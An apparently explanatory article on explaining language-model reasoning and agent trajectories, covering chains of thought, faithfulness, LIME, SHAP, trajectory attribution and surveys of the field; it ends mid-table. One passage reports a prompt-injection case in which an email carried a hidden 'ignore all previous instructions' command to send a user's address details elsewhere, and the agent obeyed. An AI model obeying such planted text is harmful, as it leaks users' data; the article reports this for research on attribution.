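# Explaining how language models reason and how language-model agents behave

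## What is there to explain when a language model reasons and acts?

Explainability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a system produced its output. Researchers developed many of its methods when that output was a single prediction, such as a label for a photograph or a credit score. But many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write pages of reasoning before they answer. Developers also connect these models to search engines, databases and booking systems, where one request can set off dozens of actions. A person who asks "why did it do that?" may be asking about the answer, the reasoning or the whole course of action, and these call for different explanations.

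### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the model, not by hand. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the model first processes an immense quantity of text in pre-training, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with more specialised examples and with rewards for desirable outputs. Programmers therefore can't point to a line of code in the finished model as the rule behind a particular answer.

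The network receives a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This continues until the model produces a marker that ends its turn. Such a model is called autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can lead to different answers.

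In each pass, the network's layers turn the tokens into long lists of numbers called activations. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position in the text use activations from earlier positions. The model therefore carries more than the words themselves from one token to the next, which matters when people treat those words as a record of its thinking.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

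A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique under this name and described it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a method called Scratchpad and to earlier work on writing out arithmetic in ordinary language.

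In the original method, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, the text given to the model. Each example has a question, the steps towards a solution and the answer. The model continues the pattern and writes steps for the new question. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simpler trigger, the instruction "Let's think step by step." One reason to expect better answers is that the network runs once per token, so writing more steps means more computation for the problem.

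When a language model reasons before answering a question x, it first samples the reasoning r from p(r | x), the probability of each possible reasoning text given the question (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). It then samples the answer y from p(y | x, r), the probability of each answer given both the question and the reasoning. When a model explains its answer afterwards, it generates the answer from the question alone, then the explanation from the question and the answer.

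A chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but this influence is not guaranteed. If the question alone already determines the model's answer, the answer's probability p(y | x, r) may stay nearly the same whatever the reasoning r contains. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested by experiment, which a separate section covers.

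In the prompted case, the user has to ask for the steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. Part of this training can be reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and is rewarded when it succeeds. A reward that depends only on the result favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, but gives no separate credit for reasoning that accurately reports the model's computation. A long chain is not necessarily informative either, since Bengio and colleagues note that reasoning models can also write irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive chains.

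### Agents, trajectories and logs

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reasons, acts through tools and reads the results. The model itself still only produces text. The acting falls to the software around it, known as a scaffold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, break the loop down as follows:

1. The model receives its instructions, a description of the available tools and whatever has happened so far.
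2. It writes a completion, often with a chain of thought, that revises a plan, prepares an answer or requests an action.
3. If the completion contains a tool call, such as a web search or a database query, the scaffold executes it.
4. The result, or an error message, goes into the text that the model receives on the next pass.
5. The loop repeats until the agent submits its answer or until it hits a limit on steps, time or cost.

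Some runs end after a few calls and others go on for thousands of steps. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at a given step, including its plan and memory, a is its action and o is the observation it gets back. The boundary between steps is partly a matter of convention. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for instance, treats a tool call and its result as a single unit because they form one exchange with the environment.

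A log is the stored record of a trajectory. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what it can hold: the prompts and instructions, the model's responses and tool calls, the output of the tools, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Whether it includes the chain of thought depends on the model and the set-up. Other parts can also be missing, and a gap can make a sensible action look arbitrary. An agent's instructions typically come from several places (the task, the scaffold, the company that provides the model), and Kirgis and colleagues point out that it can take real work to reconstruct exactly what input the agent received.

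Several agents can also work together in a multi-agent system, where agents with different roles exchange messages to complete a shared task. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents: an orchestrator that plans and directs the conversation, a coder that writes programs, an executor that runs them, and two others that handle local files and web pages. On two questions that required looking up facts online, the team exchanged 71 and 90 messages before producing an answer, and each log was more than 6,000 words long.

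Few people will read thousands of such logs, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels another system's output or log. The judge may use a rubric, a written list of behaviours to mark as satisfied or violated. Because the judge can make mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to compare its labels with those of human readers, preferably on logs not used to refine the rubric.

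### An example: eight steps at an airline

Later sections return to the following invented run. It resembles the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes database records, and must follow a policy document. In this run, a customer wants to move a flight from Friday to Sunday and will pay at most €100 for the change.

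1. The agent reads the request and writes a plan.
2. It looks up the reservation and finds an economy ticket of the cheapest type.
3. It opens the fare rules, which set the change fee at €120 for this type of ticket and €20 for a dearer type. It misreads them and notes a fee of €20.
4. It searches for Sunday flights and finds a seat that costs €50 more than the original.
5. It adds €20 and €50, gets €70, and concludes that the change is within the customer's limit.
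6. It quotes €70 to the customer, who agrees.
7. It calls the booking tool. The tool cancels the old ticket, issues a new one and returns a confirmation number. The airline charges €170, and the change is final.
8. It tells the customer that the flight has moved to Sunday at a cost of €70.

With the correct fee, the total in step 5 would have been €170, and the agent should have left the ticket unchanged and told the customer why. Everything after step 3 is reasonable given the wrong fee: the addition is correct, the quoted price matches the total, and the booking matches what the customer agreed to. The harm occurs at step 7, four steps after the mistake, and nothing in the closing message indicates that either happened.

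### One output, a chain of thought, a trajectory

Suppose someone asks why the agent wrote "€70" in its closing message. The natural way to explain a single output like this is to find the parts of the input that mattered most. Feature attribution methods do this by scoring each part of the input for its contribution to the output. They would probably give the highest scores to the €70 in steps 5 and 6. That may be entirely right as an explanation of the sentence, but it leaves out the fare rules.

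A question about a chain of thought concerns the reasoning the model wrote before answering or acting. In step 5, for example, one might ask whether the written addition led the model to go ahead, or whether it would have gone ahead whatever sum it had written. People offer chains of thought as explanations of the answer, but they are also outputs of the model and need explaining themselves.

Explaining the trajectory means accounting for how the whole run led to its result. Chen and colleagues stress that an agent's behaviour results from the accumulated influence of instructions, observations, earlier decisions and memory, and that the part responsible for an action can come many steps before it. That part may also be something the model didn't write. If the airline's database had listed the wrong fee, the agent could have made the same booking while reading everything correctly.

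### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince its reader and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what caused the model's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions, but the prediction actually depended on the defendant's postcode. The judge finds the explanation reasonable, assumes it gives the model's actual grounds, and relies on it in court. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have made the judge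 suspicious.

Asking people how good an explanation looks therefore does not test its faithfulness. They do not know how the model reached its output, so their approval can only measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. The practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for its intended use on a given task.

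Faithfulness is also different from correctness. The agent's note in step 3 gets the fare rules wrong, but if that note led to the booking, it is a faithful account of why the booking happened. A faithful record of a mistake is far more useful to someone trying to repair the agent than a tidy justification written afterwards.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Developers want to fix failures. A developer investigating the airline run needs to know that the trouble began at step 3 to decide whether to rewrite the fare page, add a check before the booking tool or replace the model. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, observe that existing work on agents mostly serves this purpose and often falls short for regulators, end users and the companies that deploy agents.

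Auditors, including regulators and independent evaluators, have to judge whether a system is fit for use, and a pass rate is less informative than it seems. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the program, or it may have copied the fix from the project's history. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails because of a syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the project both score zero, although only the second destroys someone's work. Companies that deploy these systems have the same interest as auditors, and they also know which mistakes they can tolerate in their own setting.

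Users mostly want to know whether to rely on an answer, and the stakes vary. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a doctor who uses a model to support a diagnosis and accepts its explanation unchecked. If the explanation is unfaithful, the patient may get the wrong treatment. A user seldom needs the full log. Before step 7, quoting the relevant fare rule would have helped the airline's customer more than any amount of the agent's reasoning.

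Researchers who study the model itself ask how it computes, including in runs where nothing went wrong. They may want to know whether a chain of thought affects the answer, or at what point in a text the answer is effectively determined. A convincing explanation has little value to them unless it is also faithful to the model's computation, whereas a developer in a hurry may accept any explanation that leads to a working fix.

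## How does explaining a trajectory differ from explaining a single prediction?

LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods for explaining a prediction, assume a model that takes one input, such as a job advertisement, and returns one output, such as the probability that the job is in IT. Both methods vary the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. This is practical because such a model is usually quick to run and returns the same output for the same input. An agent's run is seldom quick or repeatable, and it has no single output to explain.

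### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). For a piece of text it works as follows:

1. LIME lists the words in the text and represents each one as present (1) or absent (0).
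2. It makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few words. The coefficient of each word is that word's score.

The explanation is the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches f near the original text, π holds the weights from step 4, and Ω penalises complexity to keep the explanation short enough to read.

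Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but for one post LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a pattern in the data that would not hold elsewhere.

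LIME's explanation holds only near x. If f bends sharply even there, no linear model will describe it well, although LIME can measure and report the fit. LIME also relies on randomly altered copies of x, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this makes its explanations uncertain, even for one fixed prediction.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one particular choice of weights, without any penalty for complexity, turns the scores into Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, introduced these in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features of an input as the members and the model's output as the earnings. The score of feature i is

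φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, S is any subset of F without i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore feature i's average contribution over all orderings.

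Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that an advertisement is for an IT job, and that only two words matter:

| Words known | Probability of an IT job |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 |
| "software" | 0.70 |
| "development" | 0.40 |
| both | 0.90 |

If "software" comes first, it adds 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and if it comes second, it adds 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Its value is the average, 0.45. "Development" adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.60, the difference between the starting 0.30 and the final 0.90.

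This sum is no accident. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

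LIME's usual settings break local accuracy, consistency or both.

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset, or 2ⁿ values for n features, which is more than a million for twenty words. In practice, the software samples subsets. It also has to replace the missing features, commonly by drawing values from other examples as if all features were independent, which can create combinations that never occur in reality. This may do little harm for a job advertisement, but the steps of an agent's run depend on one another by design.

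### How a trajectory comes about

An agent's trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T) grows one piece at a time, and each piece has a different origin:

- aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ). The model picks an action, partly by chance, given its current state.
- oₜ ~ E(o | wₜ, aₜ). The environment returns an observation. It depends on the action and on the condition w of the outside world, such as the contents of an airline's database.
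- sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). The scaffold adds the action and the observation to what the model receives next.

When the run ends, a rule R(τ) marks the whole of it as a success (1) or a failure (0).

LIME or SHAP can explain a single action aₜ drawn from the policy π, because the state sₜ is an input and aₜ is an output. But sₜ is also the result of all the earlier actions and observations, and those observations came from systems outside the model. Explaining why the agent chose aₜ in sₜ therefore doesn't explain how the agent reached sₜ.

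### Attribution at step 7 of the airline run

In the invented airline run, the agent misread the change fee at step 3 and made the booking at step 7. Suppose a developer wants to explain the booking call. She deletes one piece of the context at a time and measures the probability that the model still makes the call. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Deleted text | Probability of the booking call |
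|---|---|
| nothing | 0.95 |
| the customer's agreement to €70 (step 6) | 0.15 |
| the total of €70 (step 5) | 0.80 |
| the note of a €20 fee (step 3) | 0.94 |
| the fare rules (step 3) | 0.95 |

The customer's agreement to €70 gets the highest score, the total gets the second highest, and the misread fee scores almost zero. This is a correct explanation of step 7, because once the customer has agreed to a price, the model can make the booking without using the source of that price. The developer learns that the booking depended on the €70 figure, which is wrong, but not that the mistake happened four steps earlier.

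Shapley values would help a little, because they also cover contexts that omit both the total and the agreement, where the €20 note might make a difference. But many of the contexts they cover make no sense. In one, a customer agrees to a price that nobody has quoted, and the model's response to such a text is weak evidence about the actual run.

The developer could also work backwards. She takes the €70 in step 5 as the new output to explain, and the scores point to the €20 note and the €50 difference in fares. She then does the same for the €20 note, and the scores point to the line in the fare rules about more expensive tickets. She has reached step 3, but only because she chose a new output to explain each time, and in a run of several hundred steps there may be dozens of plausible choices at every stage. The scores also don't mark the €20 as an error, because they measure influence,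 and a correct fee would have influenced the total in the same way. To see the mistake, she has to compare the note with the fare rules and the customer's ticket.

### Chance, tools and a verdict that comes at the end

If removing a word from a job advertisement changes a classifier's output, the removal caused the change. The same reasoning fails for an agent, because two runs of the same request can diverge at an early step by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of runs with a certain tool and 50% without it. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point difference itself. Reducing the error to 7 points takes about a hundred runs of each kind. Testing a perturbation can therefore take hundreds of complete runs with an agent, compared with a fraction of a second with a classifier.

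Tools also bring in causes from outside the model. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a personal assistant agent whose user asked it to read the latest email about a project. The email contained a hidden instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's address details to someone else, and the agent obeyed. The user's request was harmless, so the cause of the leak was the text that the email tool returned.

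Finally, the verdict on a run applies to the whole run. A test such as τ-Bench Airline can show that the customer ended up with the wrong booking, but it doesn't grade the individual steps. Whether a step was good or bad often depends on what came after it. Steps that look competent can end in failure, as in the airline run, while an agent that makes a clumsy tool call may read the error message and recover.

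### What reinforcement learning had already worked out

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. A chess program that learns from rewards may get no feedback until it loses the game after eighty moves. Working out which moves caused the loss is called the credit assignment problem.

A standard approach is to compare the agent's expected reward before and after it acts. Let V(s) be the average reward still to come from state s, and Q(s, a) the average if the agent takes action a in that state. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. Suppose an airline agent succeeds in 80% of runs after opening the fare rules, but in only 5% once it has written down the wrong fee. Writing that note then has an advantage of −0.75. The booking at step 7 has an advantage close to zero, because the run was already very likely to fail.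 Attribution at step 7 gave the misreading almost no weight because it measured the effect on the next action. The advantage measures the effect on success, so it attributes nearly all of the failure to the misreading.

A policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Nobody can watch thousands of games to learn how a policy behaves, so a policy summary shows viewers a few short clips instead. One way to select the clips is to look for states where the best and worst available actions have very different Q-values (expected future reward), because the choice matters most there.

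Systems with several learning agents need a way to divide the reward among them. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists work in reinforcement learning that did this with Shapley-style calculations, treating the agents as the members of the group.

Much of this carries over. Researchers can estimate the chance of success before and after a step by rerunning a language-model agent from a saved point, and anyone with ten thousand logs needs a well-chosen sample, as the audience of a game-playing program does. The tools for the calculation carry over less well. A typical game program chooses from a short list of moves, and many such programs learn a value for each move during training. A language model can write any text, and usually has no estimate of how likely each possible action is to succeed. Games can also be restarted at will, while nobody can take back a real booking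 to see what would have happened otherwise.

### A direct comparison

Chaduvula and colleagues studied explanations of both single predictions and trajectories in one paper. For single predictions, they trained two classifiers to separate IT jobs from other jobs in a collection of online postings. One was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, based on how often words occur in a posting and how rare they are elsewhere, and the other was a small neural network. They then tested whether each classifier's explanations ranked the features in a similar order when the input changed slightly. The average Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 for the logistic regression and 0.61 for the network.

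The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure as evidence that attribution is stable for single predictions. The lower figure suggests that stability depends a good deal on the model, even on an easy task with one input and one output. Stability is also weaker than faithfulness, since a method that returned the same ranking for every posting would score a perfect 1 for stability.

For agents, they collected 50 runs on τ-Bench Airline with OpenAI's o4-mini and 33 on AssistantBench, a test in which agents search the web for information, with GPT-4.1. An LLM judge read each log through Docent, a log-analysis tool, without being told whether the run had succeeded. It marked each of six rubrics as satisfied or violated. These are the rates of violation on τ-Bench Airline:

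| Rubric | What it requires of the agent | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | actions that fit the goal of the task | 0.632 | 0.419 |
| Plan adherence | a coherent plan throughout the run | 0.211 | 0.129 |
| Tool correctness | valid tool calls | 0.316 | 0.452 |
| Tool choice | the best tool for each part of the task | 0.263 | 0.290 |
| State tracking | an accurate picture of the current situation | 0.526 | 0.194 |
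| Error recovery | noticing failures and recovering from them | 0.684 | 0.677 |

Let f = 1 mean that a run violated a rubric, and y = 1 that the run succeeded. The columns of the table are P(f = 1 | y = 0) and P(f = 1 | y = 1), and the prevalence ratio is the first divided by the second. For state tracking it is 2.7. The paper also calculates a relative risk in the other direction:

RR = P(y = 1 | f = 1) / P(y = 1 | f = 0)

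Relative risk here is the success rate of runs that violated a rubric divided by the success rate of runs that did not. For state tracking it is 0.51, and the success rate was 36 percentage points lower in runs that violated the rubric. For tool correctness it is 1.24, so runs with invalid tool calls succeeded more often than runs without them. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that this rubric picks up minor errors that agents recover from, perhaps while attempting harder things.

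On AssistantBench, failed and successful runs differed most in tool choice, where the judge found a violation in 48% of failed runs and in no successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues interpret the results on the two benchmarks as different patterns of failure. In their interpretation, the agent's understanding of the situation on the airline tasks gradually becomes less accurate until it makes a final tool call that can't be corrected, while on AssistantBench a single mistake is enough to use up the agent's limited number of steps.

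They then tried to combine the two kinds of explanation. They turned each run into a short list of features, one for each rubric, and used SHAP to explain the outcome from these features. State tracking was again one of the most influential. SHAP could thus summarise which violations were associated with failure across many runs, but it could not locate the failure within a single run. The paper concludes that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably" to diagnose failures in an agent's trajectory, and that explanations of agents should start from the log.

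### How far the evidence goes

The bridging experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. A list of six labels contains no steps and no order, so no method could have found the faulty step in it. Chaduvula and colleagues did not apply SHAP or LIME to the agents' choices at each step, which would have been the direct test. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, and allow that attribution scores can be informative about a single step if they come with the alternatives open to the agent, its state, and some way to combine the scores into an account of the whole run.

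The log-based method has similar gaps. A violated rubric applies to a whole run. The judge may mention a particular step in its comments, but the paper doesn't measure how often that step is the right one. The rubric results are also correlations, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. Yet their abstract presents a relative risk of 0.51 as a causal effect, saying that poor state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". Harder tasks could easily cause both poor state tracking and failure.

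The samples are also small, and some of the figures are inconsistent. The results table for τ-Bench Airline lists 22 failures and 28 successes, but the violation rates only make sense with 19 failures and 31 successes, since 0.526 is 10 out of 19, 0.194 is 6 out of 31, and the other rates fit the same totals. For AssistantBench, the table lists 2 successes in 33 tasks, or 6%, but an accuracy of 17.39%. Partial-credit scoring might explain the AssistantBench mismatch, but not the τ-Bench one.

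Assuming the counts of 10 in 19 and 6 in 31 are right, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if state tracking and failure were unrelated, according to Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small tables of counts). With six rubrics on the same benchmark, the chance that at least one would produce a result this unlikely by luck could be as high as 16%. The result for tool choice on AssistantBench is much weaker because it rests on two successful runs, and two runs drawn at random from the 33 would both be free of that violation 29% of the time. The state-tracking result is worth following up in a larger study, but the AssistantBench figures hardly distinguish one rubric from another.

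### Attribution applied to agents

Other researchers have had some success applying attribution to agents. Qian and colleagues rebuild an agent's log piece by piece. After each piece i, they calculate ψᵢ, the log-probability of the action the model eventually took, given only the text up to that point. Each piece's score is its gain, gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. They then rate each sentence in the highest-scoring pieces by how much the action's probability falls without it and by how well the sentence supports the action on its own.

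This avoids part of the problem at step 7. When the €20 note gets its score, the €70 total is not yet in the text and can't make the note redundant. But the gain depends on the exact action. The booking call names a flight that the agent only found at step 4, so much of the credit might well go to step 4.

In the email case, the method scored the text returned by the email tool highest and, within that text, the planted instruction. In another case, a financial assistant told to be very frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave its top score to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. A test would not have caught a failure here, so a search for the step that caused the failure would not have applied.

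The evidence comes from eight trajectories, which Qian and colleagues constructed and ran on a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely led to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five marked it. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct in 94% of cases, against 81% for deleting one sentence at a time. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because the annotators could only judge which sentences looked influential.

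*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's tools. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and compares each response with the one the agent gives when it has them all. Eight tools have 256 subsets, but sampling reduces the number of runs to about 130 per prompt. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. The prompts were simple, such as a sum or a request for a share price, and Horovicz notes that the method doesn't account for the order of tool calls or for conversations of several turns. It also measures similarity to the original response whether or not that response was correct, so in the airline run, a tool that helped produce the wrong price would score just as well as one that helped produce the right price.

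*SkillShapley* (2026) applies the method to the written procedures, or "skills", that developers give their agents, and divides the credit among each procedure's steps. It points out that most ways of estimating Shapley values were designed for cases where testing another subset takes little compute, whereas here each subset requires running the agent again. The scores may help a developer decide which instructions to keep, but they describe the procedure, not what happened in a particular run.

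### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose to keep attribution and combine it with other evidence. Their Minimal Explanation Packet contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and some indication of how reliable it is. For a job-posting classifier, the packet would hold the LIME or SHAP scores, the posting with the predicted label and the model's confidence, and a measure of how stable the scores are.

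For the airline run, the explanation could be a short chain: the agent noted a fee of €20, calculated €70, quoted it and made the booking. The context would include the customer's limit of €100, the ticket type from step 2, the fare rules from step 3 and the receipt for €170. From these, a reader could spot the misread fee in a minute, without attribution scores. The reliability check could combine a rubric label for poor state tracking with a rerun from step 3 using the correct fee. If the agent then left the ticket alone, the result would support the explanation.

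A packet like this is only as good as its log. If the log left out the fare rules, the €20 fee would look like a fact and the agent's behaviour would seem faultless. Chaduvula and colleagues used the parts of the packet to organise their analysis but did not test whether the packet helps anyone find errors faster. They also leave automated what-if reruns to future work, so for now the reliability check on an agent's run consists mainly of labels from an LLM judge.

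## How do surveys classify the methods?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 classify these methods differently, largely because they set out to explain different things. Surveys of language models divide the methods by whether they examine outputs or the network's internals. Surveys of agents start from the agent's run, the record of that run, or the people who need an explanation.

### Surveys of language models

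*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates local explanations, which account for one output, from mechanistic ones, which describe how the model works inside. It lists four main kinds of local explanation: a justification the model writes in ordinary language, a chain of thought, feature attribution, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers using documents found by a search. Its tables present representative studies, and many of the mechanistic ones examine GPT-2, a small and old model.

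Their formal definition of a local explanation is narrower than their list of methods. It describes a simpler model fitted around one input, as in LIME. Feature attribution can fit this definition, but a chain of thought doesn't, because it is a text and can't be run on new inputs to compare its outputs with the model's. A retrieved document doesn't fit either. It is useful for showing what the model was given, but it doesn't show whether the model used it.

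The split also conflates two distinctions, whether a method explains a single output or the whole model, and whether it examines outputs or internals. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. This method is local because it can explain a single answer, but it is also mechanistic because it works on the internals.

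*Opening the Black Box* (2026) covers only reasoning in several steps, and divides the research into seven questions:

1. How does a model reason in several steps without writing them down?
2. How does it acquire this ability in training?
3. How far does it rely on shortcuts instead?
4. On which tasks does a chain of thought help?
5. How does writing one change the internal computation?
6. Why does it improve the answers?
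7. Does a chain of thought explain the answer?

The first three concern implicit reasoning, which takes place in the activations. A model asked which country the author of *Hamlet* came from may answer "England" at once, but to reason to that answer it must first identify Shakespeare. Researchers have found such intermediate steps in the activations of some models. In other cases, the model skips the step and associates the play directly with the country. *Opening the Black Box* cites work by Yang and colleagues in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts.

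The survey gives no procedure for choosing its literature. It acknowledges that the evidence on its second question is weak. Most of that evidence comes from toy models that researchers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. It is still unknown whether large commercial models learn to reason in the same way.

### Surveys of agents

Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Models to Systems* that when a model uses tools, an explanation should cover the model as well as which tools the system used, how it used them, and how their results influenced its behaviour. For the invented airline run, the explanation would include the fare page and the booking tool along with the model's choices.

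Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, where the Minimal Explanation Packet also appears, classify the research along five axes:

- what people can inspect: the agent's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies and outcomes
- why they want to inspect it: faithfulness, usefulness, compliance, robustness, equity or auditability
- how the explanation comes about: from the agent's own written reasoning, from analysis after the fact, from the network's internals, from logs and replay, or from dialogue with users
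- when it applies: before deployment, during the run or afterwards
- who needs it: end users, developers, auditors, regulators or other people affected

In the airline run, the fare page is a tool output and the €20 note is a belief. An auditor would want the page itself and some proof that nobody had altered it since, while the customer would want the relevant rule in plain words. The axes are useful for identifying such differences, and a company could use them to decide what to record.

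The surveys are less good at distinguishing methods. Raza and colleagues define interpretability as insight into a model's internal mechanisms, but they list AgentSHAP as an interpretability method even though it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

Raza and colleagues searched publishers' databases, Google Scholar and arXiv for work from 2017 to 2025. They name their keywords and priorities, but their description of the search does not include how many papers they found or rejected. They also compare thirteen earlier surveys, of which nine cover explainability or interpretability and four cover agents, with no overlap. However, *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), an earlier review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, also discussed how to explain those systems.

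Two later surveys focus on records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) covers provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and what it was used for. In the airline run, a provenance graph would link the fare page to the €20 note, the note to the €70 total, and the total to the booking. The survey groups the research by what such a graph traces, how it connects the pieces, when it records them, how it represents them and what purpose it serves.

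In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide work on logs into three stages: recording them, organising them, and analysing them to find anomalies, diagnose failures or assess the agent. They searched five digital libraries, found 117 candidate papers, applied three criteria, and then added recent work by hand to reach 90. They don't report how many of the 117 met the criteria, so readers can't tell how many of the 90 came from the search and how many were added by hand.

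| Survey | Subject | Main division | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | language models | local or mechanistic | the faithfulness of written explanations remains an open problem | preprint |
| *Opening the Black Box* | multi-step reasoning | seven questions, on implicit and written reasoning | the field needs causal tests in realistic settings | preprint, marked as not peer reviewed |
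| Roth and colleagues | models with tools, and agents | explanations of a model or of a system | explanations must cover tools and their causal influence | technical report |
| Raza and colleagues | agents, from design to audit | five axes | accountability for whole trajectories is a major gap | preprint |
| *From Agent Traces to Trust* | provenance in agents | what, how and when to trace, and for what purpose | shared formats and multi-agent provenance are still missing | preprint |
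| Wang and colleagues | agent logs | recording, organising, analysing | a detailed log may still lack the evidence an analysis needs | preprint |

None of the six is a peer-reviewed publication. Wang and colleagues use the layout of an ACM journal, but the journal's name and article number are still placeholders. They cite two related surveys from peer-reviewed venues, one on trajectory analysis in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* and one on evaluating agents in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Another preprint, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), covers failure attribution together with collaboration among agents. The lack of peer review matters more for claims that a topic has hardly been studied than for the categories. Readers can try out the categories themselves, but those claims depend on how well the literature was searched.

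### A classification by three questions

The surveys' categories overlap, but three questions are enough to tell most of the methods apart.

One way to classify the methods is by what they explain, which may be an answer, a chain of thought, a trajectory or a system. Explaining a system means showing what components such as a tool or a second agent contribute, often over many runs.

Methods can be classified by the access they need. Some need only the text of prompts, answers and logs. Others need replay, the ability to rerun the model or agent from a chosen point. Still others need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models seldom share with outsiders.

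One distinction is whether a method observes the material as it stands or intervenes by changing something and measuring the effect.

| Family of methods | Explains | Access | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| explanations the model writes after its answer | answer | text | observes |
| reading the chain of thought | answer | text | observes |
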